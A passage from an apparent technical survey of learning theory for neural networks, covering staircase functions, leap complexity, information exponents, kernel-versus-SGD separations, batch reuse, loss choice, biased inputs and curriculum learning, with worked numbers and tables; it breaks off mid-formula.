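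"Almost all coefficients" is weaker than it sounds, because the functions people write down often have coefficients of equal magnitude. For example, the majority of three inputs is (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ - z₁z₂z₃)/2. The theorem implies nothing about any particular function of this kind.

Training in two phases makes the proof possible, but the same order of learning appears when both layers train together. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on staircases of one, two and three terms. The inputs were Gaussian with different variances, instead of ±1. The number of distinct drops in the loss matched the number of terms in the target.

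They predicted the times of these steps, roughly, from a model with only a few variables. For z₁ + z₁z₂ its loss is

½(1 - c₁p₁q₁)² + ½(1 - c₂p₁p₂q₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ describe how strongly the first layer passes on each input, q₁ and q₂ are output weights for the two terms, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Because p₁ appears in both brackets, as it grows to fit z₁ it also increases the gradients for p₂ and q₂, which are needed to fit the second term. Turnbull and colleagues did not derive this model from the network by controlled approximations. It also can't describe units that specialise in different inputs, so it becomes less accurate for targets where such specialisation matters.

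### Methods with fixed features gain nothing from easy terms

A kernel method uses features, which are functions of the input, that are fixed before training. It predicts with a weighted sum of these features and learns only the weights. A network behaves the same way if its hidden weights barely change during training.

With N examples, such a method predicts with a combination of at most N functions, which depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. By Parseval's identity, N functions can capture on average at most a fraction N/(n choose k) of a parity of k inputs. For n = 50 and k = 3, capturing half of a typical parity takes at least 9,800 examples and at least 9,800 features.

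Abbe and colleagues proved that a kernel method needs on the order of n³ examples and features to learn the three-term staircase, just as it does for the product alone. The kernel method can learn the term z₁ from few examples, but this changes only the weights on its features, so z₁z₂z₃ remains as hard to find as before. In a network trained by SGD, learning z₁ changes the hidden units, and the network can learn the whole staircase from a number of examples proportional to n.

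The gap widens for longer staircases. If the number of terms grows slowly enough with n, SGD still needs only polynomially many examples, while every method with fixed features needs more than any polynomial number. Statistical query algorithms can also learn these functions efficiently, by finding the terms one at a time with at most n queries each. To do this they must choose later queries based on earlier answers, which a method with fixed features can't do.

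Kernel methods can learn hierarchically if their features are updated. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) describes a procedure that fits a kernel machine, uses the derivatives of the fitted function to reweight the data, and fits again. Repeating these steps learns hierarchical polynomials efficiently.

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) analyses functions that apply one polynomial to the value of another. If the inner polynomial has degree 2 and the outer one degree 3, a single kernel method needs on the order of n⁶ examples. Training a three-layer network one layer at a time needs about n². Each stage of this training is itself a kernel method, but the first finds the inner polynomial, so the second only has to learn a function of one variable.

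### Hierarchical staircases and depth

The merged-staircase property predicts what is learnable only while the number of relevant inputs stays fixed. Suppose the target contains each of 100 inputs as a separate term, plus the product of 50 of them. This target has the property because the product introduces no new inputs. But the single-input terms don't indicate which 50 inputs are in the product, so finding it is as hard as learning a parity of 50 inputs.

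Networks with one hidden layer also need many examples to learn long staircases. In the proof by Abbe and colleagues, the number of examples grows doubly exponentially with the number of relevant inputs. They conjecture that the growth must be at least exponential unless the network has more layers.

Recent work on depth studies functions whose terms combine whole earlier terms instead of adding single inputs to them. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, studied data generated as a tree with the label at its root. The label expands into s symbols, each of these into s more, and so on for L levels, with m possible expansions per symbol. The network receives only the last level as input and has to recover the label.

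They proved that a convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time, needs roughly mᴸ examples. Earlier researchers had conjectured that shallow networks need about m to the power sᴸ. With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 5, the two counts are about a thousand and 10¹⁹, though the second still rests on a conjecture.

Training layer by layer works here because the label correlates with the lower-level parts of the data. A lower layer must also not distort its features by fitting higher-level structure, and the next layer must be able to use what it learns. Other proofs for deep networks avoid these conditions by giving the training algorithm the correct intermediate results.

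In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) proved both halves of a separation for another class of targets, which they call hierarchical staircases. The definition builds up a collection that starts with the constant 1 and all single inputs. Each round adds every term of the target that is a product of at most D members of the collection, where D is a constant. The target is a hierarchical staircase if the collection eventually contains all its terms.

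With D = 2, each round can double the degree. One example with eight inputs is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈,

with coefficients that give the pairs, the fours and the eight the same total squared size. Ren, Wang and Lee call functions of this form deep quadratic functions. In general the learner doesn't know which inputs form pairs, or which pairs form fours. These functions fail the merged-staircase property, because their smallest terms already bring in two inputs each. A layer that tests all products of two can still find them. For n = 1,024 there are about two million candidates per layer, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ parities in total.

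Each layer of their network forms these products and fits a weighted sum of them to the target. The algorithm adjusts one weight at a time and sets it to zero if it stays small. This also removes duplicates, because if two candidates compute the same parity, the first accounts for the whole term and leaves nothing for the second to fit. The products with nonzero weights become inputs to the next layer.

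The class also contains some less artificial functions, such as decision trees that test each input in at most one place. The decision trees that are hard for query algorithms don't fit this description, because a tree that computes a parity must test the same input in many branches.

The other half of the result is that a network with a constant number of layers cannot approximate deep quadratic functions for large n if its width is polynomial, its activations are smooth and its weights are not too large. Such a network is close to a polynomial whose degree is only a power of log n. A polynomial of degree below √n has no correlation with terms of √n or more inputs, and these terms make up at least a third of the target's squared size. For n = 1,024, they make up six of the ten levels. The network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least ¼, compared with 1 for a network that always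 outputs zero.

The separation between deep and shallow networks depends on the limit on the weights. A unit with a cosine activation can compute the parity of any number of inputs, because cos(πj) is +1 for even j and -1 for odd j. One hidden layer of 1,023 such units represents the function for n = 1,024 exactly. But the unit for all 1,024 inputs needs a weight vector of norm 50, which grows like √n. Ren, Wang and Lee show that a deep network can compute the function with weight matrices of norm at most 5 at every layer, whatever n is.

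The theorem is also a statement about very large n. It allows weight matrices of norm 2 in the case of two hidden layers only if n is above 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The number of examples it requires for learning deep quadratic functions grows roughly like n¹⁰. For n = 1,024, this is more than 10³⁴ per layer, even without the constants. The training procedure selects features one by one, and it is still unknown whether ordinary gradient descent on all layers at once can learn these functions.

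## How the largest jump sets the training time

For functions without the merged-staircase property, the number of examples SGD needs grows faster than n, but the 2022 theorem gives no estimate of how much faster. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues proposed that the number depends on the function's leap. This is the largest number of new inputs that any term brings in when we take the terms in the best order. If S₁, ..., Sₘ are the sets of inputs in the terms, the leap is the smallest value of

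max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ ... ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

that any order can achieve. Functions with the merged-staircase property have leap 1, and a parity of k inputs has leap k. Three more examples:

| Function | New inputs per term, in the best order | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

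The last two functions both have terms of degree 1, 3 and 6. Their leaps differ because the six-input term shares three inputs with the earlier terms in one function and only two in the other.

### From the leap to a number of steps

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD with one example per step reaches a small error after about n^max(leap - 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, and not much earlier. Each step takes about n operations per hidden unit, so the total time is about n^max(leap, 2). The conjecture covers fully connected networks of polynomial size whose starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so it excludes specially built networks like Abbe and Sandon's. It also excludes a negligible set of coefficients, because some symmetric functions, such as z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, take longer to learn than most functions with the same leap.

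A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the next term needs L new inputs, with L at least 3. A unit's weights on these inputs start at about 1/√n. If they are equal, their common value w grows at a rate proportional to wᴸ⁻¹, as in the disjoint-PolyNet. With step size η, w reaches a size that doesn't depend on n after T ≈ n^(L/2-1)/η steps. Over those steps, sampling noise moves each weight at random by about η√T. This movement stays below the starting size of 1/√n only if η is at most about 1/√(nT). Substituting the largest such η into the formula for T gives T ≈ nᴸ⁻¹. For n = 100 and L = 4, that is about a million steps with a step size of about 1/10,000.

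Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower theorem than the conjecture. It covers Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that the hidden weights are trained before the output weights. While the output weights stay fixed, the error doesn't shrink, so the hidden weights would keep growing. To prevent this, a projection after each step rescales the small weights and caps the large ones. They proved that, with a suitable activation, the predicted number of steps is enough for sums of nested products in which every term adds at least two inputs, such as z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅.

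With a constant step size, the proof gives the right total but overestimates the time for smaller jumps. A step size small enough for a jump of L inputs slows a jump of j inputs to about n^((L+j)/2-1) steps. For n = 100, L = 4 and j = 2, this is 10,000 steps instead of 100. Adjusting the step size during training fixes this when the jumps increase in size. In simulations, networks seem to make each jump in the shorter time even with a constant step size, and no one has explained why.

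For inputs of ±1, results by Glasgow for k = 2 and by Kou and colleagues for larger k support the conjecture's upper limit. For the lower limit, the evidence is a proof by Abbe and colleagues about correlational statistical queries, which return only averages of the label times a function of the input. A learner restricted to such queries needs on the order of n^leap of them. Like other query limits, this bound does not strictly apply to online SGD. The leap also does not limit every algorithm. Abbe and colleagues mention a method by Chen and Meka that learns polynomials that depend on a few unknown directions of a Gaussian input. It needs about n examples and about n³ time, whatever the leap.

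Adding easier terms to a target can greatly reduce the number of examples SGD needs. Abbe and colleagues compare three functions that all contain the product of 2k inputs. The table gives the scaling of the number of examples for each function at n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Kernel, k = 2 | SGD, k = 2 | Kernel, k = 3 | SGD, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁...z₂ₖ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
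| z₁...zₖ + z₁...z₂ₖ | 10⁸ | 100 | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| Full staircase up to z₁...z₂ₖ | 10⁸ | 100 | 10¹² | 100 |

A kernel method needs on the order of n²ᵏ examples for each of these functions, because only the degree matters. SGD needs n²ᵏ⁻¹ for the product alone, nᵏ⁻¹ if the target also contains the product of the first k inputs, and n for the full staircase. For k = 2, adding just z₁z₂ helps as much as adding the full staircase, up to logarithmic factors, because jumps of one and two inputs both take about n steps.

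### Plateaus and drops

The leap also predicts the shape of the loss curve. Suppose a network with 100 inputs has learned the first term of z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅. Its weights on z₂ to z₅ are still about 0.1, so the gradient for each contains a product of the other three, or 0.001. The network is near a saddle, where changing one of these weights hardly affects the loss but increasing all four together lowers it. The loss stays flat while these weights grow. Once they are large, the network quickly fits the new term and the loss drops. If another term needs further inputs, the network is now near the next saddle.

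Abbe and colleagues simulated this with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units, training both layers together with a constant step size. The target was the sum of four products, of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. If the network fits each term completely before the next, its mean squared error falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The conjecture predicts these times:

| Term | New inputs | Predicted steps | For n = 100 |
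|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | n | 100 |
| z₁...z₅ | 4 | n³ | 1 million |
| z₁...z₉ | 4 | n³ | 1 million |
| z₁...z₁₄ | 5 | n⁴ | 100 million |

The observed times roughly agreed. A simulation at a single n can't establish the exponents, since 100n² and n³ are equal when n = 100. The two middle terms are more informative because they have five and nine inputs but took about equally long to learn, as we would expect if training time depends on the number of new inputs rather than the degree.

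Abbe and colleagues also trained five-layer networks on z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ with 50, 100, 200 and 400 inputs. The plateaus became more distinct as n grew. The conjecture explains this too, because the time spent near a saddle grows with n, while the time needed to fit a term whose inputs the network has already found hardly depends on n.

Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics or incremental learning. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that it occurs in linear networks and in some two-layer nonlinear networks with specific training data. It is still an open problem whether training moves from saddle to saddle until it ends, especially in deeper networks.

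### Gaussian inputs and the information exponent

For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace parities. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² - 1 and He₃(z) = z³ - 3z, and different ones are uncorrelated. The leap now counts each new input as many times as its degree, so He₃(z₁) has leap 3, the same as z₁z₂z₃. If a unit has weight w on z₁, its correlation with He₃(z₁) is proportional to w³, so the gradient is proportional to w². A single small weight can therefore delay learning as much as a product of several small weights does.

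This extends an earlier result for targets that depend on a single unknown direction. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied a learner that adjusts a weight vector of length 1. They assumed that the average loss depends only on m, the correlation between this vector and the unknown direction. At a random start, m is about 1/√n. The information exponent is the degree of the first nonzero term after the constant when we expand the loss in powers of m.

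Suppose the label is the third Hermite polynomial, He₃, of the input's component along an unknown direction, and the learner uses the same function as its activation. The average squared loss is proportional to 1 - m³, where m is the overlap between the learned and unknown directions, so the information exponent is 3. For n = 500, m starts at about 0.045, and the slope that training follows is proportional to m², which is about 0.002. Adding He₁ to the target and the activation gives the loss a term linear in m, so the slope is no longer small at the start. Abbe and colleagues saw this difference in five-layer networks with 500 inputs, where the loss stayed on a plateau for He₃(z₁) but not for He₁(z₁) + He₃(z₁).

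Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online SGD needs about n examples if the information exponent is 1, n log n if it is 2, and n^(exponent-1) if it is larger, up to further logarithmic factors. They also proved that, under conditions on the step size, substantially fewer examples are not enough. For exponents of 2 or more, SGD uses almost all the examples to reach a correlation that stays above zero as n grows. It then needs at most on the order of n more to reach nearly perfect correlation. With n = 1,000 and an exponent of 3, the first stage takes roughly a million examples and the second a thousand, ignoring constants.

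Larger batches can shorten the search without using more examples. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues showed in *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (2024) that this works up to a batch size of about n^(exponent/2), beyond which larger batches no longer help. For n = 100 and an exponent of 4, SGD could process the million examples in about 100 steps of 10,000 examples each.

The information exponent describes only the start of training, while the leap also covers every later stage. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅, the start is easy because z₁ gives an immediate signal, but learning the second term then requires picking up four new inputs at once.

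One complication is that Gaussian inputs have no preferred axes, so we can rotate the coordinates without changing the learning problem. In its original coordinates, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has leap 1. With u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ - z₂)/√2, the same function is

√2·u₁ + ½He₂(u₁) - ½He₂(u₂).

Here u₂ first appears with degree 2, so the leap is 2. For networks whose starting weights favour no direction, Abbe and colleagues therefore use the largest leap over all rotations.

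### Two neurons that learn in leap order

A target that is the sum of two ReLU units also combines an easy direction with a harder one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed this case for Gaussian inputs in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*. The target units have weight vectors of length 1, at an angle of at most 90° to each other. The network also has two ReLU units, and its weights start small and follow the exact population gradient in infinitesimal steps.

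The direction halfway between the two target vectors has leap 1, because the linear parts of both units add along it. The direction of the vectors' difference has leap 2. Reversing the sign of the input along this direction only swaps the two target units, so their sum stays the same and can't contain a linear term in that direction.

The network learns the directions in this order. Both weight vectors first turn towards the halfway direction, then grow until they are close to a saddle where the two units are identical. If the target vectors are at right angles, each weight vector then has a length of about 0.76, and the loss is about 13% of that of a network that always outputs zero. The two units then move apart, and each converges to one of the target units.

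Near the saddle, the difference between the two units grows exponentially. For target vectors at right angles, it doubles about every 1.2 units of training time along the correct direction and grows half as fast along irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues proved that the number of inputs, n, adds about ½ log n to the time before the units separate. Their proof assumes conditions that sufficiently small random starting weights satisfy with constant probability. Multiplying n by 100 therefore adds only about 2.3 units of time. In their experiments, the separation time also grew roughly linearly with log n, while the time from separation to the final solution hardly changed. A jump of two should behave this way, because a weight that starts at about 1/√n and grows in proportion to its size takes time proportional to log n to become large.

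The analysis also includes the hidden units' influence on one another, which the proof by Abbe and colleagues leaves out. They choose the weights and step size so that this influence is very small while the first layer trains. For the two-unit target, training each unit independently to maximise its correlation with the target would send every unit to the halfway direction. The units separate only because each one responds to the part of the target that the other already fits.

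Li and colleagues proved that the network reaches the correct solution from almost every starting point. They also proved that when both weight vectors are nonzero, the loss has no local minima other than the correct solutions. Because they use the exact gradient, their results concern training time and do not show how many examples training needs.

### Other learners that follow the same hierarchy

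Reweighted kernel machines also benefit from easier terms, even though they don't use gradient descent on a network. After each fit, the procedure in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* rescales each input according to the average squared derivative of the fitted function with respect to that input. The next fit uses fresh data and gives more weight to the inputs that affected the prediction more.

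One experiment used the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with 500 inputs. With about 270 examples per round, the first kernel machine could identify only x₁ and x₂. Once these had large weights, later rounds also identified x₃ and x₄. This works because a kernel machine's derivatives can identify relevant inputs even when its error is still large.

The paper proves that a target of leap L can be learned in a constant number of rounds with slightly more than n^(L-1/2) examples per round. With n = 10,000, this is about 100 examples for leap 1, where SGD needs about 10,000. For leap 2 it is about a million, while SGD should again need about 10,000. In the paper's experiments, however, the reweighted kernel machines usually did better than neural networks trained with Adam, and otherwise did about equally well.

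The kernel machines also learned x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, one of the symmetric functions that can slow SGD. The linear terms let the first fit identify all three inputs, and the next kernel machine can then fit any function of them. The difficulty with this function therefore comes from how networks train.

Decision trees also need more examples when the leap exceeds 1, and the increase is much larger than for gradient descent. The usual method for building trees is greedy and splits the data at each step on the input that correlates best with the label. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved that this method needs only on the order of log n examples for almost all functions of leap 1, but exponentially many for any function of higher leap.

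For the product x₁x₂, neither input correlates with the label until the tree has split on the other, so the first splits are effectively random. With 1,000 inputs and a million examples, a path through a balanced tree has about 20 splits, and the chance that it includes x₁ or x₂ is about 4%. But in a neural network, both weights start slightly away from zero and can grow together.

The table compares how the number of examples grows with n when the number of relevant inputs is fixed. It omits logarithmic factors except for trees, and the figures for SGD are partly conjecture.

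| Learner | Leap 1 | Leap L, at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel machine with fixed features, target of degree D | nᴰ | nᴰ |
| Reweighted kernel machine, per round | slightly above n^(1/2) | slightly above n^(L-1/2) |
| Online SGD on a neural network | n | nᴸ⁻¹ |
| Greedy decision tree | log n | exponential in n |

The target thus determines the order in which inputs become detectable, and very different learners can use that order, but how hard each jump is depends on the learner. Trees and reweighted kernel machines also rely on the relevant directions being individual inputs, while a network with suitably symmetric starting weights learns equally well after the inputs are rotated.

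The leap ignores the size of the coefficients, so it can be misleading. The function αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 for any nonzero α, but leap 2 if α is zero. Tan and colleagues proved that greedy trees need at least on the order of 1/α² examples to learn this function, as long as 1/α² is not exponentially large in n. For α = 0.01, that is about 10,000 examples. SGD has a similar problem because it must average out the noise in its gradients.

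### Many relevant inputs and other input distributions

Like the merged-staircase theorem, the conjecture assumes a fixed number of relevant inputs, so the cost of fitting a function of them is only a constant factor. With many relevant inputs, that cost can dominate. Abbe and colleagues give an example with P relevant inputs:

z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃ + ... + P·z_P + a product of some of these inputs.

Suppose the learner knows in advance that the product contains, say, every second input in this order. The function has leap 1, and a query algorithm can tell which input is which from the coefficients of the single inputs, then write down the product without further queries. A neural network still has to learn to compute a parity of P/2 inputs, which may be hard even after it has found them.

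Fitting can be slow even when only three inputs are relevant. When Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 1,000 units on the three-term staircase with 50 Gaussian inputs, its weights quickly aligned with the relevant inputs, but it was slow to fit the terms. A five-layer network fitted them better and faster, although two layers are enough to approximate the function.

The theory for reweighted kernel machines allows the number of relevant inputs to grow only slowly with the total number of inputs, n. For a target of leap 1 and degree 4, with n^1.4 examples per round, it allows up to about n^0.1 relevant inputs, which is about four when n is one million.

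The conjecture also assumes independent inputs with the same distribution, either Gaussian or uniform on ±1. If Gaussian inputs have different variances, the leap alone doesn't determine the training time. In the model by Turnbull and colleagues, which roughly predicts the loss curves of real networks, He₂(z₁) takes about ten times as long to learn if the variance of that input is ten times smaller. Even with equal variances, the model predicts that z₁z₂ takes √2 times as long to learn as He₂(z₁), although both have leap 2. Their experiments matched this ratio.

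Abbe and colleagues leave other input distributions for future work, as well as training that reuses examples, for which they conjecture a smaller exponent. Biased inputs can make learning much easier. If each bit is +1 more often than -1, the product z₁z₂z₃ correlates with each of its three bits individually, so a target that requires a jump of three under uniform inputs gives a signal about each bit from the start. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) extends this idea to functions of a few unknown directions.

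## Changing the signal while the target stays the same

The leap predicts training times for online SGD on fresh examples with independent, unbiased inputs. We can change any of these conditions while keeping the target and architecture the same. If SGD then learns a function it couldn't learn before, the network must already have been able to represent it. But a weak gradient signal may not have been the only obstacle, because many such changes also add information to the data, give the network more computation steps, or alter the set of functions that fit the training examples.

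### Two steps on the same batch

In online training, SGD discards each batch after one step. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when SGD takes further steps on the same batch. The inputs are Gaussian, the batch size is a fixed multiple of n, and only the hidden weights are trained. The paper proves that two steps are enough to find many directions for which online SGD needs on the order of n² examples or more.

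Suppose a hidden unit computes σ(w·x). The first step adds every training input to w, scaled in proportion to its label y. A Gaussian input has a squared length of about n, so on each training example w·x shifts by roughly c·y, where c depends on the step size and the unit. The other examples in the batch also contribute to the shift, but with random signs, so they mostly act as noise. On a fresh example, the shift would not include a term from that example's own label.

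In the second step, the gradient contains y·σ′(w·x), and w·x now contains c·y. Expanding σ′ as in the staircase calculation gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on, each multiplied by the input. The gradient therefore includes correlations between the inputs and powers of the label, even though the labels themselves are unchanged.

Take the target He₃(z) = z³ - 3z, where z is the input's component along an unknown direction. The label y is uncorrelated with z, and so is y². But the average of y³z is

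945 - 9·105 + 27·15 - 27·3 = 324,

so the cube of the label reveals the direction. Dandi and colleagues trained a single ReLU unit on this target with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. With fresh batches the unit learned nothing, whereas a second step on the same batch gave it a clear correlation with the unknown direction. The theory for online SGD requires about n² examples here, or 25 million.

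Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to about n^(leap/2), or n for a leap of 1 or 2. Dandi and colleagues disproved this by showing that a multiple of n is enough for many functions, whatever their leap. Once the network has found the directions, it needs only on the order of n more examples to reach any desired accuracy.

Reusing a batch doesn't change the target, the network, the loss or the input distribution. It does make the target harder to identify from the data, because 15,000 fixed examples rule out fewer functions than an endless supply. The unit still finds the right direction sooner, which is strong evidence that the gradient was the obstacle.

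The method fails when the target is symmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of z leaves it unchanged. Every function of the label is then unchanged too, so none of them correlates with z. In the experiments, training failed to learn the even function He₄ with or without reuse. When the target was made of two identical units with different inputs, training found the sum of the two inputs but not their difference, again with or without reuse.

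The product z₁z₂z₃ of three Gaussian inputs is also hard in this sense. Reversing the signs of any two inputs leaves the product unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with z₁, z₂ or z₃ alone. But the squared label correlates with z₁² - 1, so squaring reduces the leap from 3 to 2. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) credits Chen and Meka with a transformation that reduces the leap to at most 2 for any polynomial of a few Gaussian directions. If the target is a sum of features whose number grows like a power of n, learning it can still require a number of examples that grows like an arbitrarily high power of n, even if the learner can transform the labels.

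Dandi and colleagues expect the effect to extend beyond exact reuse of examples. Real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass can include nearly the same example several times. Theories that assume fresh, independent examples may therefore underestimate how well ordinary training works.

### The loss as a choice of label transformation

The choice of loss can also transform the labels. In the gradient of the squared loss, the label y appears only as a factor, so the gradient measures correlations with y itself. The absolute loss |u - y|, where u is the network's output, has derivative +1 with respect to u when u is above y and -1 when it is below. Its gradient therefore depends on the label only through whether y is above or below the threshold u, and changing u moves that threshold.

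Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, turned this into a general theory. They call a set of inputs detectable if some permitted function of the label y correlates with a product of zero-mean functions, one for each input in the set. The leap is the largest number of new inputs added in any one step when the learner takes detectable sets in the order that keeps this number smallest. For the squared loss, the only permitted function is y itself, and on uniform ±1 inputs this gives the usual leap. For the absolute loss, the detectable sets are the same as if every function of y were permitted.

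For example, consider

f = z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃

with uniform ±1 inputs. It has no terms with a single input, so its leap is 2. But its square is

f² = 4 + 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 2(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃),

which correlates with each input separately. A threshold works as well. The label exceeds 3 only when all three inputs are +1, and whether this happens correlates with each of them. With the absolute loss, the leap is therefore 1.

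Joshi and colleagues proved that learning requires the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance to grow like n^leap, and that this growth is enough. For some targets with P relevant inputs, the leap is P - 1 under the squared loss but only 1 when the learner may use every function of the label. They also showed that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the leap for a given loss describes which targets online SGD can learn from a number of examples proportional to n.

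Changing the loss is an even cleaner test than reusing batches. When the labels have no noise, the squared and absolute losses are zero for the same functions. With noisy labels, the best function can depend on the loss, because the mean label for each input minimises the squared loss and the median minimises the absolute loss.

Transforming the label does not help with a parity. When y is +1 or -1, every function of y is a constant plus a multiple of y, so a transformed label correlates only with what the original label already correlated with. This identity is also why the limit on a parity's gradient signal holds for any loss. As Joshi and colleagues point out, learners with correlational queries are as powerful as learners with general queries when labels take only two values. To strengthen a parity's signal, we have to change the inputs, the starting weights or the supervision.

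### Biased inputs

Suppose each bit is independently +1 with probability p, so its mean is μ = 2p - 1. As before, multiplying the label by a relevant input leaves a product of k - 1 bits, and multiplying it by an irrelevant one gives a product of k + 1. These products now average μᵏ⁻¹ and μᵏ⁺¹ instead of zero. The difference between a relevant and an irrelevant input is therefore

(2p - 1)ᵏ⁻¹ - (2p - 1)ᵏ⁺¹,

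which doesn't depend on n. For k = 5 it takes these values:

| p | μ | Average of label times relevant input | Average of label times irrelevant input | Difference | Examples until noise of 1/√B equals the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.00006 | 0.0015 | 424,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 455 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 46 |
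| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.037 | 750 |

The difference shrinks again near p = 1 because almost every bit is +1, and bits that hardly vary provide little information about the label. Strong bias also makes the parity easy to approximate. At p = 0.99, the label of a five-input parity is +1 on about 95% of the examples, so a network that always outputs +1 looks accurate without having learned the parity. A fair test must therefore include uniform inputs.

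Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, used a different distribution. Half of their examples were uniform, and in the other half the k relevant bits were all equal. Because k was odd, each relevant bit in this second half had the same sign as the label. Over the whole distribution, every relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label, while irrelevant bits have none. After one gradient step, some hidden units respond mainly to the sum of the relevant bits, and further training combines these units into the parity. They also proved that a method with fixed features needs either the number of features or the size of the weights to grow exponentially with k.

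Their experiment separates networks from fixed features, but it is a weak test of the gradient explanation because one could find S from the inputs alone. Any two relevant bits have a correlation of ½, and all other pairs are uncorrelated.

### Sorting the examples

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, avoided this problem by giving every bit the same bias, relevant or not. They drew a small fraction ρ of their examples from this biased distribution, where most bits are +1, and the rest from the uniform distribution. They then compared training on randomly ordered examples with a curriculum that starts with the biased ones. One can identify these without knowing S by counting the -1s in each example.

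The order matters because uniform examples add noise but no correlation between the label and single bits. Suppose ρ is 1%, p is 0.99 and k is 5. In a mixed batch, the difference from the table shrinks from 0.037 to 0.00037, and averaging the noise down to that size takes about 7.5 million examples. If we select the biased examples first, we need only 750 of them, which we can expect to find among 75,000 examples. Compared with a batch of only biased examples, we therefore need 1/ρ² times as many examples if we mix, but only 1/ρ times as many if we select first.

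In their theorem, a network with one hidden layer and width on the order of n learns any parity of a fixed number of inputs in about n steps if the biased examples come first. The hidden weights start at zero. A modified hinge loss subtracts the average label, which cancels the signal for irrelevant inputs and leaves the difference above for relevant ones. Training then fits the output weights on all the examples. If the examples are randomly ordered, k is at least 6 and ρ is about n⁻⁴, every fully connected network with about n weights needs on the order of n² steps.

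This separation is in the number of steps, and it requires batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, which is 10¹⁶ for n = 100. The theorem therefore has little relevance to training at a practical size.

Abbe and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on a parity of five out of 100 inputs, with p = 0.99 and batches of 64. At some training set sizes between 10,000 and a million examples, the curriculum reached nearly perfect accuracy where random order did not, and its advantage was largest at ρ = 1%. With a million examples, the networks could learn the parity even from uniform inputs. When SGD drew fresh examples at every step, the number of steps needed with the curriculum did not depend on ρ, but training without it took more steps as ρ fell. At ρ = 50%, the curriculum was harmful.

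In the experiments with fixed training sets, both orders end with training on the same examples, so the same functions fit the data. The curriculum changes only the path training takes, so it is better evidence for the gradient explanation than training on biased inputs alone.

The benefit seems limited to the start of training. For the target x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆...x₁₁, the curriculum helped with the five-input term but not with the six-input one. It hardly helped with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁...x₆), whose first term is already easy. Once the network has learned the lowest-degree term, any remaining large jump is as hard to learn from uniform inputs as it was before. Abbe and colleagues suggest using several stages with gradually more -1s in the inputs, but did not test this.

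### Starting weights

For the parity of all n inputs, the starting weights alone can decide whether training succeeds, since ±1 weights work and Gaussian ones do not. We can calculate the signal in the ±1 case. Let m be the number of inputs that differ in sign from their weights. The unit's sum is then n - 2m, and the label is (-1)ᵐ times the product of the weights. Apart from that sign, the correlation between the label and the ReLU output is

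2⁻ⁿ Σ (-1)ᵐ (n choose m) (n - 2m), summed over m < n/2.

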